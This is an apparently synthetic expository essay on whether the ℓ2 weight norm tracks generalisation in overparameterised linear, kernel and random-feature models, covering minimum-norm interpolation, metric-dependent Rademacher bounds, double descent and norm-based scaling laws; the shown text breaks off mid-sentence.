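# Does the ℓ2 norm of the weights track generalisation? Overparameterised linear and kernel models, and the choice of metric

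## Weights, features and what a norm is meant to measure

The norm of a weight vector measures its size. The most common norm is the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers have long used it as a proxy for the complexity of a fitted model. The reasoning is that a model with small weights cannot bend sharply enough to memorise noise, so its error on new data should stay close to its error on the training data. Doing well on new data is called generalisation.

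The idea matters most for overparameterised models, which have more adjustable weights than training examples. Such a model can usually fit its training labels exactly in infinitely many ways. These fits all have zero training error and the same number of parameters, so neither measure can distinguish the fits that generalise well from those that generalise poorly. The size of the weights does differ between fits, which makes it an obvious candidate for distinguishing them.

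The size of a weight depends on the units of its input. Recording a length in centimetres instead of millimetres divides that input by ten, so its weight must be multiplied by ten to keep every prediction the same. This changes the norm of the weights but not the error on new data. Each choice of units therefore amounts to a different norm, and we can't say whether "the norm" tracks generalisation without specifying which one. Linear models are a good setting for studying this because nearly everything in them has a formula.

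### The linear model and its shortest interpolator

Take the model

f(x) = ⟨w, Φ(x)⟩,

where the feature map Φ is a fixed function that turns an input x into a vector of P numbers, w is a vector of P weights, and the angle brackets stand for the inner product. The model is linear in its weights and can be as curved as one likes in x: the features may be powers of x, or waves of many frequencies, or the gradients of a neural network with respect to its parameters. Stack the feature vectors of the n training inputs as rows and the result is the n × P feature matrix, written Φ with no argument. An interpolator is a weight vector that fits every training label exactly, so that Φw = y.

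Suppose P is larger than n and the rows of Φ are linearly independent. Then the interpolators fill a flat set of dimension P − n, and one of them is shorter than all the others. To find it, try a weight vector built only from the training features, w = Φᵀα, with α a list of n numbers. Substituting gives ΦΦᵀα = y. The matrix K = ΦΦᵀ is the kernel matrix: its entry in row i and column j is the inner product of the feature vectors of inputs i and j. Under the assumption just made it has an inverse, so α = K⁻¹y and

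ŵ = ΦᵀK⁻¹y.

Any other interpolator is ŵ + z for some nonzero z with Φz = 0. Such a z is orthogonal to ŵ, because ⟨z, ŵ⟩ = (Φz)ᵀK⁻¹y = 0, so ‖ŵ + z‖² = ‖ŵ‖² + ‖z‖² by Pythagoras. This is larger than ‖ŵ‖², so ŵ is the minimum-norm interpolator.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, gives an example with one training input, which has features (1, 2) and label 1. The interpolators are the weight vectors on the line w₁ + 2w₂ = 1. The kernel matrix is 5, and the minimum-norm interpolator is ŵ = (1/5, 2/5), with squared norm 1/5.

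With more data, the singular value decomposition shows what the length consists of. Baratin, George and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Regularization via Neural Feature Alignment*, write the feature matrix as Φ = Σⱼ √λⱼ uⱼvⱼᵀ. The uⱼ are orthonormal directions in the space of labels, the vⱼ are orthonormal directions in the space of weights, and the λⱼ are the eigenvalues of K. In these terms

ŵ = Σⱼ (uⱼᵀy / √λⱼ) vⱼ  and  ‖ŵ‖² = yᵀK⁻¹y = Σⱼ (uⱼᵀy)² / λⱼ.

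Fitting a component of the labels along a strong direction, one with a large λⱼ, takes much less weight than fitting a component of the same size along a weak direction.

Plain training produces this solution. The squared loss ½‖Φw − y‖² has gradient Φᵀ(Φw − y), which is a combination of the rows of Φ. Gradient descent that starts from zero therefore never leaves the span of those rows, and ŵ is the only interpolator in that span. Zhao proves this for gradient flow, the limit of infinitely small steps, on the condition that the flow converges to an interpolator. That condition holds here because the residual r = Φw − y obeys dr/dt = −Kr and every λⱼ is positive, so the component of r along uⱼ decays as e^(−λⱼt). With finite steps of size η, the component is multiplied by 1 − ηλⱼ at each step, so training fits the directions with large λⱼ first.

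The result depends on starting from zero. If training starts somewhere else, the component of the initial weights orthogonal to the training features never changes. The model fits the training labels just as well, but its predictions on other inputs are different.

Ridge regression penalises the norm explicitly by adding ½λ‖w‖² to the loss. Its solution, Φᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹y, tends to ŵ as λ goes to zero.

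The length of ŵ is also a property of the function it computes. With the kernel k(x, x′) = ⟨Φ(x), Φ(x′)⟩, the fitted function is f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ), where α = K⁻¹y as before. Every kernel has an associated space of functions, its reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), with its own norm. The squared RKHS norm of f is αᵀKα = yᵀK⁻¹y = ‖ŵ‖². More generally, the RKHS norm of a function is the smallest ℓ2 norm among all weight vectors that produce it. For f, that vector is ŵ, because any vector that produces f also fits the training labels, and ŵ is the shortest vector that fits them.

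This tie between weights and functions is special to linear and kernel models. Rannen Triki, Berman and Blaschko (2017), in *Function Norms and Regularization in Deep Networks*, point out that one can permute the neurons in a neural network, or scale one layer up and another down, without changing the function. Rescaling the layers does change the norm of the weights, so two networks that compute the same function can have different norms. Linear models have a milder version of this problem. For a fixed feature map, the function determines the norm of ŵ, but rescaling the feature map changes the kernel and therefore the RKHS norm.

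### Why size should limit capacity

Older theories of generalisation suggested that the number of training examples should grow at least in proportion to the number of adjustable weights, but neural networks in practice did not seem to need that many. *The sample complexity of pattern classification with neural networks* (Bartlett, 1998) argues that if a large network reaches small squared error on the training set with small weights, its performance depends on the size of the weights rather than their number.

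The conference version, *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important*, gives a rate for networks of L layers in which the absolute values of the weights into each unit sum to at most A. With m training examples and d inputs, the gap between the true misclassification rate and an estimate from the training set shrinks like (cA)^(L(L+1)/2) · √(log d / m), up to logarithmic factors, where c is a constant. The number of hidden units does not appear in this expression. Bartlett read the result as support for early stopping and for weight decay, which penalises large weights during training.

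The norm here is ℓ1, the sum of absolute values, not ℓ2. The claim that models with small weights generalise was tied to a particular norm from the start.

Researchers on support vector machines, which were then a new kind of kernel classifier, usually chose between models by dividing the radius of the smallest sphere around the training data in feature space by the margin, the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest example. The margin is 1/‖w‖, so this ratio equals the radius times the ℓ2 norm of the weights. *Kernel-dependent support vector error bounds* (Schölkopf, Shawe-Taylor and colleagues, 1999) replaced the ratio with a criterion that uses the eigenvalues of the kernel matrix to account for how the data lie inside the sphere. On real data, the new criterion predicted the shape of the curve of test error against kernel width well.

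*Input space versus feature space in kernel-based methods* (1999) reviews how the shape of the mapped inputs affects capacity. In *Entropy Numbers, Operators and Support Vector Kernels*, Williamson, Smola and Schölkopf (1999) use the kernel's eigenvalues to bound the number of distinguishable functions that a unit ball of weights can produce.

Baratin and colleagues extend this reasoning from the shape of the data to the shape of the set of solutions. Training on many different samples produces a cloud of weight vectors. If the cloud is round, the smallest ball around it is a fair description of what training can produce. If the cloud is long and thin, the ball is nearly all empty, and a bound based on the whole ball is looser because it must also cover functions that training never reaches.

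### A bound for every metric

To make "pays for" precise one needs a measure of how rich a class of functions is. The empirical Rademacher complexity of a class F on n training inputs is

R̂(F) = E_σ [ sup over f in F of (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ f(xᵢ) ],

where the σᵢ are independent coin flips, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. In words: label the inputs at random, find the function in the class that agrees best with those labels, and average the agreement over many random labellings. A class with a single function scores zero. A class that contains every pattern of ±1 outputs on the training inputs, and nothing larger, scores one.

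The quantity matters because it bounds test error. For two-class problems, fix a class F and a margin γ before seeing the data. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, every f in F satisfies

misclassification rate ≤ training margin loss + (2/γ) R̂(F) + 3√(ln(2/δ) / 2n).

The training margin loss counts a misclassified example in full, and counts in part an example that f classifies correctly by less than γ.

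Now for the norms. Let A be any invertible P × P matrix. The matrix g = AAᵀ is a metric, meaning a rule for computing lengths, and the rescaled norm it defines is

‖w‖_A = √(wᵀAAᵀw) = ‖Aᵀw‖₂.

With A equal to the identity this is the ordinary ℓ2 norm. Consider the class of all functions ⟨w, Φ(x)⟩ with ‖w‖_A ≤ M_A. Baratin and colleagues bound its complexity as follows:

R̂ ≤ (M_A / n) · √(Tr K_A),

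where K_A is the kernel matrix of the rescaled features A⁻¹Φ(x), and the trace Tr is the sum of its diagonal entries. The proof is short, and everything in it turns on one identity.

1. Move A from one side of the inner product to the other: ⟨w, Φ(x)⟩ = ⟨Aᵀw, A⁻¹Φ(x)⟩, since wᵀA·A⁻¹Φ(x) = wᵀΦ(x). Changing the weights to Aᵀw and the features to A⁻¹Φ leaves the function alone.
2. Put w̃ = Aᵀw. The condition ‖w‖_A ≤ M_A becomes ‖w̃‖₂ ≤ M_A, and because A is invertible, w̃ ranges over the whole ordinary ball of that radius.
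3. For fixed coin flips, the quantity to maximise is ⟨w̃, s⟩ with s = Σᵢ σᵢA⁻¹Φ(xᵢ). The best w̃ points along s and has full length, so the maximum is M_A‖s‖₂.
4. Expanding the square gives ‖s‖₂² = σᵀK_Aσ. Hence R̂ = (M_A/n) · E_σ[√(σᵀK_Aσ)], exactly.
5. The average of a square root is at most the square root of the average (Jensen's inequality). The average of σᵢσⱼ is 1 when i = j and 0 otherwise, so only the diagonal of K_A survives, and the average of σᵀK_Aσ is Tr K_A.

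Only the fifth step loosens the bound, and by the Khintchine–Kahane inequality it does so by at most a factor of √2. That is too little to explain a bound that is far too large for a trained model. In that case, either the ball has the wrong shape or much of what it contains is irrelevant to the model.

When A is the identity, the trace is the sum of the squared lengths of the feature vectors. If none of these is longer than R, the bound is at most M·R/√n, which again contains the product of radius and weight norm.

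### The same function in other units

Take two features with mean square 1 on the n training inputs, and the function f = φ₁ + φ₂. Both weights are 1, so ‖w‖² = 2. The trace of the kernel matrix is 2n, so the bound is √2 · √(2n)/n = 2/√n.

If we measure φ₂ in units ten times larger, the feature becomes φ₂/10 and its weight becomes 10. The function is the same at every input, but its squared norm is now 1 + 100 = 101, the trace is n(1 + 0.01), and the bound is √(101 × 1.01)/√n = 10.1/√n.

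With 10,000 training examples and a margin of 1, making the units ten times larger raises the complexity term in the error bound from 0.04 to about 0.20. Making them a hundred times larger raises it to about 2, which makes the bound useless because an error rate can't exceed 1. In general, with n training examples and units s times larger, the term is proportional to (s + 1/s)/√n. It is smallest at s = 1, where the two features have equal strength.

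Both bounds are true, but they apply to different classes of functions, each of which contains f. In the original coordinates, the first class is the disc w₁² + w₂² ≤ 2. The second is the ellipse w₁² + 100w₂² ≤ 101, which extends to about ±10 along φ₁ but only about ±1 along φ₂. The ellipse includes functions very different from f, such as 10φ₁, and most of the increase in the bound comes from covering them.

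Baratin and colleagues search for the A that makes the bound smallest. But the error guarantee requires a function class fixed before the data arrive, so it does not hold for an A fitted to the training labels.

### Test error as a norm around another point

The quantity that a norm is supposed to track turns out to be a squared norm itself. Suppose the labels are y = ⟨w*, Φ(x)⟩ + ε, where w* is the true weight vector and ε is noise with mean zero and variance σ², independent of x. The expected squared error of a fixed w on a new example is σ² plus

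E[⟨w − w*, Φ(x)⟩²] = (w − w*)ᵀ Σ (w − w*),  with  Σ = E[Φ(x)Φ(x)ᵀ].

Σ is the feature covariance (without subtracting the mean), and the expression is the excess test error. If no weight vector reproduces the target exactly, the formula still holds when w* is the best linear predictor and we add a constant that does not depend on w.

Excess test error is the squared distance from w to w* in the metric Σ, whereas ‖w‖² is the squared distance from w to zero in the identity metric. The two are equal for every w only when Σ is the identity and w* is zero, meaning that the features are uncorrelated with unit strength and there is no signal to learn.

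Baratin and colleagues describe the feature covariance Σ as the metric that weights inherit from functions, because wᵀΣw is the model's mean square output, which is its squared L2 norm over the input distribution. This quantity does not depend on the units of the features. If the features are rescaled to A⁻¹Φ and the weights to Aᵀw, the covariance becomes A⁻¹Σ(A⁻¹)ᵀ, so the factors of A cancel and wᵀΣw keeps its value. The squared ℓ2 norm of the weights becomes wᵀAAᵀw, which generally differs from wᵀw.

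The eigenvalues of the feature covariance Σ limit how far the two lengths can differ. If λ_max and λ_min are the largest and smallest eigenvalues, then λ_min‖w‖² ≤ wᵀΣw ≤ λ_max‖w‖². When the features are isotropic, all the eigenvalues are equal and the two lengths are proportional. When the features are strongly anisotropic, the lower bound is very weak, so a weight vector can be very large and still barely change the output.

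Rannen Triki and colleagues used each norm as the penalty in a kernel classifier for 17 classes of flower, trained on a tenth of the images, and got similar accuracy from both. They chose the strength of each penalty by cross-validation, so the result shows that either norm can serve as a regulariser on this one dataset. It is weaker evidence about whether the two norms would rank a given set of solutions the same way.

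When P exceeds n, Σ is a poor metric for measuring capacity, even though test error is a distance in it. Setting g = Σ in the Rademacher bound makes the average of Tr K_A over training sets exactly nP, so the bound is roughly √(P/n) times the root-mean-square output of the model, which again amounts to counting parameters. The ball of functions with small root-mean-square output contains functions that are large at the n training inputs and tiny elsewhere, and these can match random labels very well.

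The reference point causes trouble of its own. Expand the excess error and the term −2wᵀΣw* appears, which rewards agreement with the target. No norm of w alone contains that term. So a longer vector can be the better one even when it points in exactly the same direction. *Shrinkage to Infinity* (2025) studies what happens when one multiplies the minimum-norm interpolator by a constant c. The expected error is quadratic in c, with its minimum at

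c = E[ŵᵀΣw*] / E[ŵᵀΣŵ],

and under general conditions the best c is above 1. Inflating the shortest interpolator improves it, even though the result no longer fits the training labels.

Zhao's small example shows that the error can fall as the norm rises. If the two features are uncorrelated, with mean squares 1 and 4 over the input distribution, and the target is φ₂/2, then w* = (0, 1/2). The interpolator (0.2, 0.4) has excess error 0.2² + 4 × 0.1² = 0.08. Multiplying these weights by 1.18 lowers the error to 0.059 but raises the squared norm from 0.20 to 0.28.

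### Measuring a solution and selecting one

A metric can enter in two places, and the arithmetic looks so similar that it is easy to slide from one to the other.

Measuring means computing ‖w‖_A after the model has been trained. Changing A then changes the value of the norm but not the solution, as in the units example.

Or someone can rescale the features first and then train. Gradient descent from zero on the features A⁻¹Φ finds the shortest w̃, and since ‖w̃‖₂ = ‖w‖_A, in the original coordinates it finds the interpolator with the smallest rescaled norm,

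w = g⁻¹Φᵀ K_A⁻¹ y.

That is selecting. A different A now gives a different function, with different predictions and a different test error. (Choosing A well in advance is the idea behind weighted interpolators.)

Reparameterising the weights can also change which interpolator is selected. In Zhao's second treatment of the same problem, each weight is the square of another variable, and gradient flow runs on that variable from a tiny positive start. As the start shrinks to zero, the limit under standard regularity conditions is the nonnegative interpolator with the smallest ℓ1 norm. The choice of optimiser also affects the selection. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) cites results that Adam and SignSGD, two common alternatives to gradient descent, select the interpolator with the smallest ℓ∞ norm (the size of the largest single weight) in various regimes.

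Each norm ‖w‖_A comes from an inner product, so its minimum-norm interpolator has a closed form. *Minimum Norm Interpolation via the Local Theory of Banach Spaces* (2026) notes that statistical analysis has concentrated on such norms, and that the interpolators for other norms, such as ℓ1 and ℓ∞, generally have no closed form.

The table below shows three interpolators of the single training example, which has features (1, 2) and label 1. The input distribution is the same as before. The last two columns give the excess test errors for two possible targets, both consistent with the training label. Predicting zero everywhere would give an excess test error of 1 for either target.

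| How training selects the weights | Weights on φ₁, φ₂ | w₁² + w₂² | w₁² + 100w₂² | Sum of absolute weights | Error if the target is φ₁ | Error if the target is φ₂/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent on φ₁ and φ₂ | 0.20, 0.40 | 0.20 | 16.04 | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 |
| Gradient descent on φ₁ and φ₂/10 | 0.96, 0.02 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.003 | 1.85 |
| Gradient flow on square roots of the weights, tiny start | 0, 0.50 | 0.25 | 25 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0 |

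Each solution is necessarily the shortest of the three in the norm it minimises, but none of the norms predicts test error well for every target. If the target is φ₁, the norm w₁² + 100w₂² puts the three solutions in the right order of test error, and the other two norms put the best solution last. If the target is φ₂/2, the ℓ1 norm gets the order right, the ℓ2 norm swaps the best two, and w₁² + 100w₂² reverses the order completely. The ℓ2 norm does fairly well on the second target because φ₂ is the stronger feature. Short weight vectors can represent a target that lies along the strong directions of the features, and the degree to which a target lies along them is called its alignment.

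The norm used to select an interpolator can differ from the norm used to measure it. *Closed-form ℓr norm scaling with data for overparameterized linear regression* (2025) selects the interpolator with the smallest ℓp norm and then measures it in a family of ℓr norms. As the training set grows, some of those norms level off and others keep growing, even though all of them are computed from the same weights.

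## Regression with equal-strength features and with random features

With isotropic features of unit strength, the excess test error of the fitted weights ŵ is an ordinary squared distance:

‖ŵ − w*‖² = ‖ŵ‖² + ‖w*‖² − 2⟨w*, ŵ⟩.

The overlap between the fitted weights ŵ and the true weights w* is their inner product, ⟨w*, ŵ⟩. If the overlap stays constant while the norm changes, error and norm rise and fall together. If the norm grows and the overlap increases by more than half the increase in the squared norm, the error falls.

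So knowing that the features are isotropic, which ought to be the easiest case for the ℓ2 norm, isn't enough to tell whether the norm tracks generalisation. That also depends on whether the norm changes because of more training data, more features or a different ridge penalty. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Re-examining Double Descent and Scaling Laws under Norm-based Capacity via Deterministic Equivalence*, derive the excess test error R as a function of the squared norm N in several such cases, with both averaged over the label noise.

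### Replacing the training sample with a formula

The fitted weights depend on the training set, so N and R are random, but in a large problem two training sets of the same size give nearly the same values. A deterministic equivalent is a formula that approximates these values. It depends on the feature covariance, the true weights, the noise variance and n, but not on the particular training set. Liu (2025), a co-author of the paper, calls this a "law of large samples/dimensions" in the slides *Be aware of model capacity when talking about generalization in machine learning*.

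The formulas depend on a number κ that acts as an effective ridge penalty. If the feature covariance has eigenvalues sⱼ and the explicit penalty is λ, then κ solves

n − λ/κ = Σⱼ sⱼ/(sⱼ + κ).

On average, the fit recovers a fraction sⱼ/(sⱼ + κ) of the true weight along direction j. When P exceeds n, κ stays positive even at λ = 0, since n examples cannot determine P weights. If every sⱼ is 1, the equation at λ = 0 becomes P/(1 + κ) = n, so the recovered fraction is n/P in every direction.

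Wang and colleagues prove that the formulas for the norm are accurate to a relative error of about 1/√n, with high probability, when the data are well-behaved with power-law eigenvalues and the ridge penalty is not too small.

### More data, same features

Take isotropic features and let u = n/P be below 1. The minimum-norm interpolator has an average overlap of u‖w*‖² with the true weights. Its signal part is the projection of w* onto n random directions, and the average squared length of that projection is also u‖w*‖². Fitting the noise adds σ²u/(1 − u). Hence

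N = u‖w*‖² + σ²u/(1 − u)  and  R = (1 − u)‖w*‖² + σ²u/(1 − u).

Eliminating u gives the relation between error and norm for P > n:

R = √([N − (‖w*‖² − σ²)]² + 4‖w*‖²σ²) − σ².

This is one branch of a hyperbola, with its lowest point at N = ‖w*‖² − σ². When n exceeds P, least squares has a single solution, which equals w* on average. The overlap is then ‖w*‖², so R = N − ‖w*‖², which is a straight line.

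Wang and colleagues plot the case P = 500, ‖w*‖² = 10 and σ² = 1. The table below covers this case, first without a ridge penalty and then with a penalty of 50.

| n/P | N, no ridge | R, no ridge | N, ridge | R, ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.11 | 9.11 | 0.90 | 9.10 |
| 0.50 | 6 | 6 | 4.26 | 5.74 |
| 0.684 | 9 | 5.32 | 5.58 | 4.42 |
| 0.90 | 18 | 10 | 6.84 | 3.16 |
| 1 | infinite | infinite | 7.30 | 2.70 |
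| 1.125 | 18 | 8 | 7.77 | 2.23 |

Without the ridge penalty, the solution with the smallest norm in the table is nearly the worst of the finite solutions. Its error of 9.11 is only slightly below the error of 10 from predicting zero everywhere. The norm is small because the model has learned very little from 50 examples, so a small norm here means underfitting. The norm then grows about eightfold while the error falls to 5.32. Error and norm rise together only beyond N = 9, because most of the increase in the norm then comes from fitting noise.

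The ridge columns show a different relation. The penalty 50 equals Pσ²/‖w*‖², the best choice for isotropic features whatever the value of n. At this penalty

R = ‖w*‖² − N,

and error falls by exactly as much as the squared norm grows. The reason is geometric. If the average inner product of ŵ and ŵ − w* were not zero, then multiplying ŵ by some constant would lower the error, and the penalty would not be optimal. The two vectors are therefore orthogonal on average, and Pythagoras gives ‖w*‖² = N + R. Along this path, a larger norm always means a better model.

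Changing the penalty at fixed n gives another curve. At n/P = 0.9, raising the penalty from zero to 50 reduces the squared norm from 18 to 6.84 and the error from 10 to 3.16. As the penalty then increases towards infinity, the norm shrinks towards 0 and the error rises back towards 10. This is the U-shape we would expect from the old argument for small weights, in which the model overfits if the weight vector is too long and underfits if it is too short.

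### Double descent

The infinite entries in the table are an extreme case of double descent, a well-known pattern in how test error changes with the number of parameters. Error first follows the U-shaped curve described in textbooks, falling and then rising as the model overfits. It peaks near the interpolation threshold, the point at which the model can first fit every training label, and often falls again as more parameters are added. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) demonstrated and named this pattern in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*.

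One of their experiments used 10,000 images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and a model built from random Fourier features. Each feature is a wave with a randomly drawn frequency, and training adjusts only the weights on the waves. At 10,000 features the classifier had no predictive ability. With more features, the error dropped below the lowest point of the original U-shaped curve. The kernel machine that corresponds to infinitely many features did best.

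The ℓ2 norm of the weights peaked at the same place and then fell. Belkin and colleagues thought this explained the second descent, arguing that a larger set of features contains smoother interpolators with smaller norms, and that the minimum-norm rule finds them. In a one-dimensional example with ten data points, the norm, scaled to allow for the number of features, was about 695 with 40 features and 159 with 4,000.

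The minimum-norm solution divides each component of the labels, including the noise, by a singular value of the feature matrix. *Analysis of Interpolating Regression Models and the Double Descent Phenomenon* (McKelvey, 2023) shows that adding a feature can't raise the smallest singular value while P < n and can't lower it once P ≥ n. The smallest singular value is therefore lowest at P = n, so noise increases the norm and the prediction error most there, producing the peak.

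A peak at P = n can be avoided, however. McKelvey also constructs a sequence of frequencies for which the columns of the feature matrix are orthogonal and have equal norm up to P = n. All the singular values are then equal, so no direction amplifies the noise more than any other.

A preference for small norms also does not fully explain generalisation. *A Farewell to the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2021), an overview of the theory, points out that minimum-ℓ2-norm interpolation fails catastrophically at reconstructing some signals. Likewise, in the table, norm and error both rise sharply at the threshold, but far from the threshold the interpolator with the smallest norm also has one of the largest errors.

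### More random features, same data

Belkin and colleagues varied the number of features, whereas in the table above the number of examples varies. To study the effect of the number of features, Wang and colleagues use random-feature models in general. Training such a model means drawing P features at random, freezing them and fitting only the weights on top, which amounts to training the last layer of a two-layer neural network. P is the model's width, and as it grows the model approaches regression with a fixed kernel.

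Fix n and suppose P > n, with no ridge penalty. Write N∞ and R∞ for the squared norm and the error at infinite width. The formulas of Wang and colleagues simplify to

N = N∞ · P/(P − n)  and  R = R∞ + κN∞ · n/(P − n).

Here κ solves the same equation as before, but with the kernel's eigenvalues in place of the sⱼ, so it does not depend on the width. Subtracting N∞ from the first formula and R∞ from the second gives

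R − R∞ = κ(N − N∞).

Error increases linearly with the norm. As the width grows, the model approaches the kernel solution, and both the error and the norm decrease.

Suppose the kernel has 2n equally strong directions and, as before, the target has squared length 10 and the noise variance is 1. Then κ = 1 and N∞ = R∞ = 6, as in the n/P = 0.5 row of the table. At widths of 4n, 2n and 1.1n, the squared norm and the error are equal, at 8, 12 and 66 respectively. The solution with the smallest norm always has the lowest error here, unlike in the linear model with growing n.

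The double descent disappears when the error is plotted against the norm. The error traces a U below the threshold and follows the rising line above it. The paper's title, *The φ Curve* (NeurIPS 2025), refers to the shape of the combined plot. The error still explodes at P = n, but so does the norm, which pushes the peak off the right-hand edge of the plot. The main finding is that, for a fixed kernel, target and training-set size, the error rises with the norm across all models with P > n.

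Label noise causes only part of the peak in these models. *The generalization error of random features regression* (2019) contrasts linear regression, where the variance alone produces the peak, with random features regression, where the bias also diverges. In the example above, five sixths of the term that diverges at the threshold comes from the target and one sixth from the noise, so clean labels would leave most of the peak in place.

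Wang and colleagues checked the random-feature formulas with 100 training examples and noise variance 0.01. The kernel's eigenvalues fell as k^(−1.5), where k is the rank of the direction, and the target's coefficients fell as k^(−1.1). The measured norms and errors were close to the predicted curves.

For eigenvalues k^(−α), the slope of the line is approximately (n/C)^(−α), where C = π/(α sin(π/α)). In the experiment the slope is about 0.004, so an extra 100 in squared norm corresponds to an extra 0.4 in error. The line becomes flatter with more data, so the same norm can correspond to different errors for training sets of different sizes.

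### Equal norm, unequal error

The norm rises up to the threshold and falls after it, so most values of the norm occur twice, once on each side. Wang and colleagues conclude that when two models have the same norm, the overparameterised one has the lower error. This holds for their random-feature models. In the example with 2n equally strong directions, the model with N = 18 below the threshold has an error of about 31, and the one above it has an error of about 18.

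The result is reversed for the isotropic linear model when n varies. At N = 18, the underparameterised solution has an error of 8 and the overparameterised one has an error of 10, and the underparameterised solution also has lower error at every other norm they share. Crossing the threshold with n fixed means adding features, but crossing it with P fixed means removing training examples, which puts the overparameterised model at a disadvantage.

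A model of Fourier series makes the reversal easy to see. Xu, Shen and Zhao (2026), in *Double Descent for Random Fourier Series Models*, take a random signal made of D frequencies with total squared size 1, observe about n of D noisy values, and fit them with about P of the D frequencies. They derive exact formulas for the error on both sides of the threshold. The last term in their formula is the expected squared norm of the fitted weights, so for large D the result becomes

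R = N + 1 − 2·min(n, P)/D.

Between two fits with equal norms, the one with the larger min(n, P) has the lower error. This is the overparameterised fit when n is fixed and the width P varies, and the underparameterised fit when P is fixed and n varies. The formula therefore produces both the finding of Wang and colleagues and its reverse.

The model with the lower error at equal norm may not be the best model overall. Suppose we observe half the values and the noise has twice the energy of the signal. The best overparameterised fit uses every frequency and has norm N = 1.5 and error R = 1.5. An underparameterised fit with the same norm uses about 19% of the frequencies and has error 2.12. But a model with no features has norm zero and error 1, lower than both. Xu and colleagues accordingly find that overparameterised models typically do better when noise is low and that underparameterised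 ones may be preferable when it is high.

### Noise in strong and weak directions

Equal strengths hide another difference between norm and error. For linear features with eigenvalues sⱼ, the noise contributes

σ² Σⱼ sⱼ²/(sⱼ + κ)² ÷ (n − Σⱼ sⱼ²/(sⱼ + κ)²)

to the error. Its contribution to the squared norm has the same denominator, but the numerator is σ² Σⱼ sⱼ/(sⱼ + κ)². Comparing the numerators term by term, a direction with eigenvalue s adds 1/s times as much to the norm as to the error. Noise fitted along a direction of strength 0.01 counts a hundred times more heavily in the squared norm than in the predictions.

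When n exceeds P and there is no ridge penalty, this leads to an exact rule:

R = P(N − ‖w*‖²) / Σⱼ(1/sⱼ).

With isotropic features the rule reduces to R = N − ‖w*‖², as before. If half of the eigenvalues are 1 and the other half are 0.01, each unit of error corresponds to 50.5 units of extra squared norm, nearly all of it in the weak directions. Rescaling the features to equal strength would reduce this ratio to 1. The predictions would stay the same, because least squares with n > P fits the same function however the features are scaled.

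When P exceeds n, the bias complicates matters further. Wang and colleagues give only approximations near the threshold for linear features with power-law eigenvalues, and the relation between the bias parts of error and norm changes with the way the target spreads over strong and weak directions. (Many weak features can even make overfitting harmless while the norm keeps growing.)

### A scaling law that changes sign

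Scaling laws describe how test error falls as data and model size grow, usually as a product or sum of powers. Wang and colleagues replace model size with the norm. They let the width grow as n^q and set the ridge penalty to n^(1−ℓ), with eigenvalues k^(−α) and target coefficients k^(−(1+2αr)/2). For r between 0 and 1/2, the error then behaves like

R ∝ n^a · N^b,

where the exponents a and b depend on q and ℓ.

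In four of the five regimes, b is positive, so at a given n a larger norm means a larger error. In the fifth, where the width grows slowly relative to the data, b = −2r/(1 − 2r), which is negative. The paper's experiment uses α = 1.5 and r = 0.4, so b = −4 in this regime, and doubling the squared norm divides the error by 16. With these values, the regime covers widths that grow more slowly than about n^0.45, provided the ridge penalty is weak enough.

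The range of r explains the negative sign. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026), which uses the same power-law assumptions, notes that r > 1/2 corresponds to a target inside the kernel's RKHS. For r < 1/2 the target lies outside it, and no weight vector of finite norm produces the target exactly, so better approximations need ever larger norms. When a model has few features for the amount of data, its error comes mainly from approximating the target poorly, and the norm grows as the model improves.

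### Other ways to count capacity

Statisticians have alternatives to the norm that also go beyond counting parameters. The degrees of freedom of a ridge fit are

df₁ = Σⱼ sⱼ/(sⱼ + κ)  and  df₂ = Σⱼ sⱼ²/(sⱼ + κ)².

A direction counts as nearly one parameter if it is much stronger than κ, and as nearly none if it is much weaker. Without a ridge penalty, df₁ equals n until n reaches P. Wang and colleagues tested both counts in linear ridge regression with 1,000 features, eigenvalues 1/k and a varying number of examples. Both counts increase with n, so the error still shows a double descent when plotted against them.

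Curth and colleagues (2024) proposed a generalised effective number of parameters, which measures how strongly predictions on test inputs depend on the training labels. For ridge regression, Wang and colleagues show that this number equals the variance part of the test error multiplied by n/σ². It therefore captures the error from noise but misses the bias. In the first row of the table above, the variance without ridge is 0.11 and the total error is 9.11, so this measure would miss nearly all of the model's error.

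Neither measure uses the training labels, so neither contains information about the target, whereas the norm does because the labels determine the fitted weights. This is an advantage, but the norm is still not sufficient, because the hyperbola also contains ‖w*‖² and σ², which are unknown in practice, and because one has to know which side of the threshold the model is on. Wang and colleagues consider both alternatives less suitable than the norm, but they explicitly do not claim that the ℓ2 norm, or any other norm, is the best measure of capacity.

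### Two-layer networks on real images

In an appendix, Wang and colleagues trained both layers of a two-layer network rather than only the last. They used 4,000 MNIST images, randomly corrupted 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels, and varied the number of hidden units. They trained each network for 2,000 passes through the data and repeated every setting ten times.

Test error showed double descent as the network grew, but the ordinary ℓ2 norm of all the weights kept rising, so plotting error against that norm still showed double descent. The distance of the weights from their starting values did little better, because it fell gently past the threshold and eventually seemed to rise again.

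The path norm rose up to the threshold and fell afterwards, as the ℓ2 norm did in the random-feature models. To compute it, one squares every weight, feeds the network an input of all ones and adds up the outputs. In the overparameterised networks, the test error was almost linear in the path norm. Liu also cites a larger comparison by Jiang and colleagues (2020), in which the rank correlation with generalisation was 0.073 for the ℓ2 norm of the weights and 0.373 for the path norm.

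The path norm multiplies the squared weights along each path from input to output. Scaling one layer up and the next one down by the same factor changes the ℓ2 norm but not the path norm, because the scaling cancels in these products.

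## Features of unequal strength, and the bound optimised over metrics

Using a norm to measure capacity requires choosing how much weights in weak directions count relative to those in strong ones. The ℓ2 norm counts them equally. Baratin and colleagues argue in an appendix titled "Which Norm for Measuring Capacity?" that this is a poor choice for strongly anisotropic features. They propose using the metric that minimises the Rademacher bound for the trained model.

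### Why the solutions scatter unevenly

Suppose the labels are y = ȳ + ε, where ȳ is fixed and ε is independent noise with variance σ². The minimum-norm interpolator ŵ is linear in the labels, so the noise shifts it by

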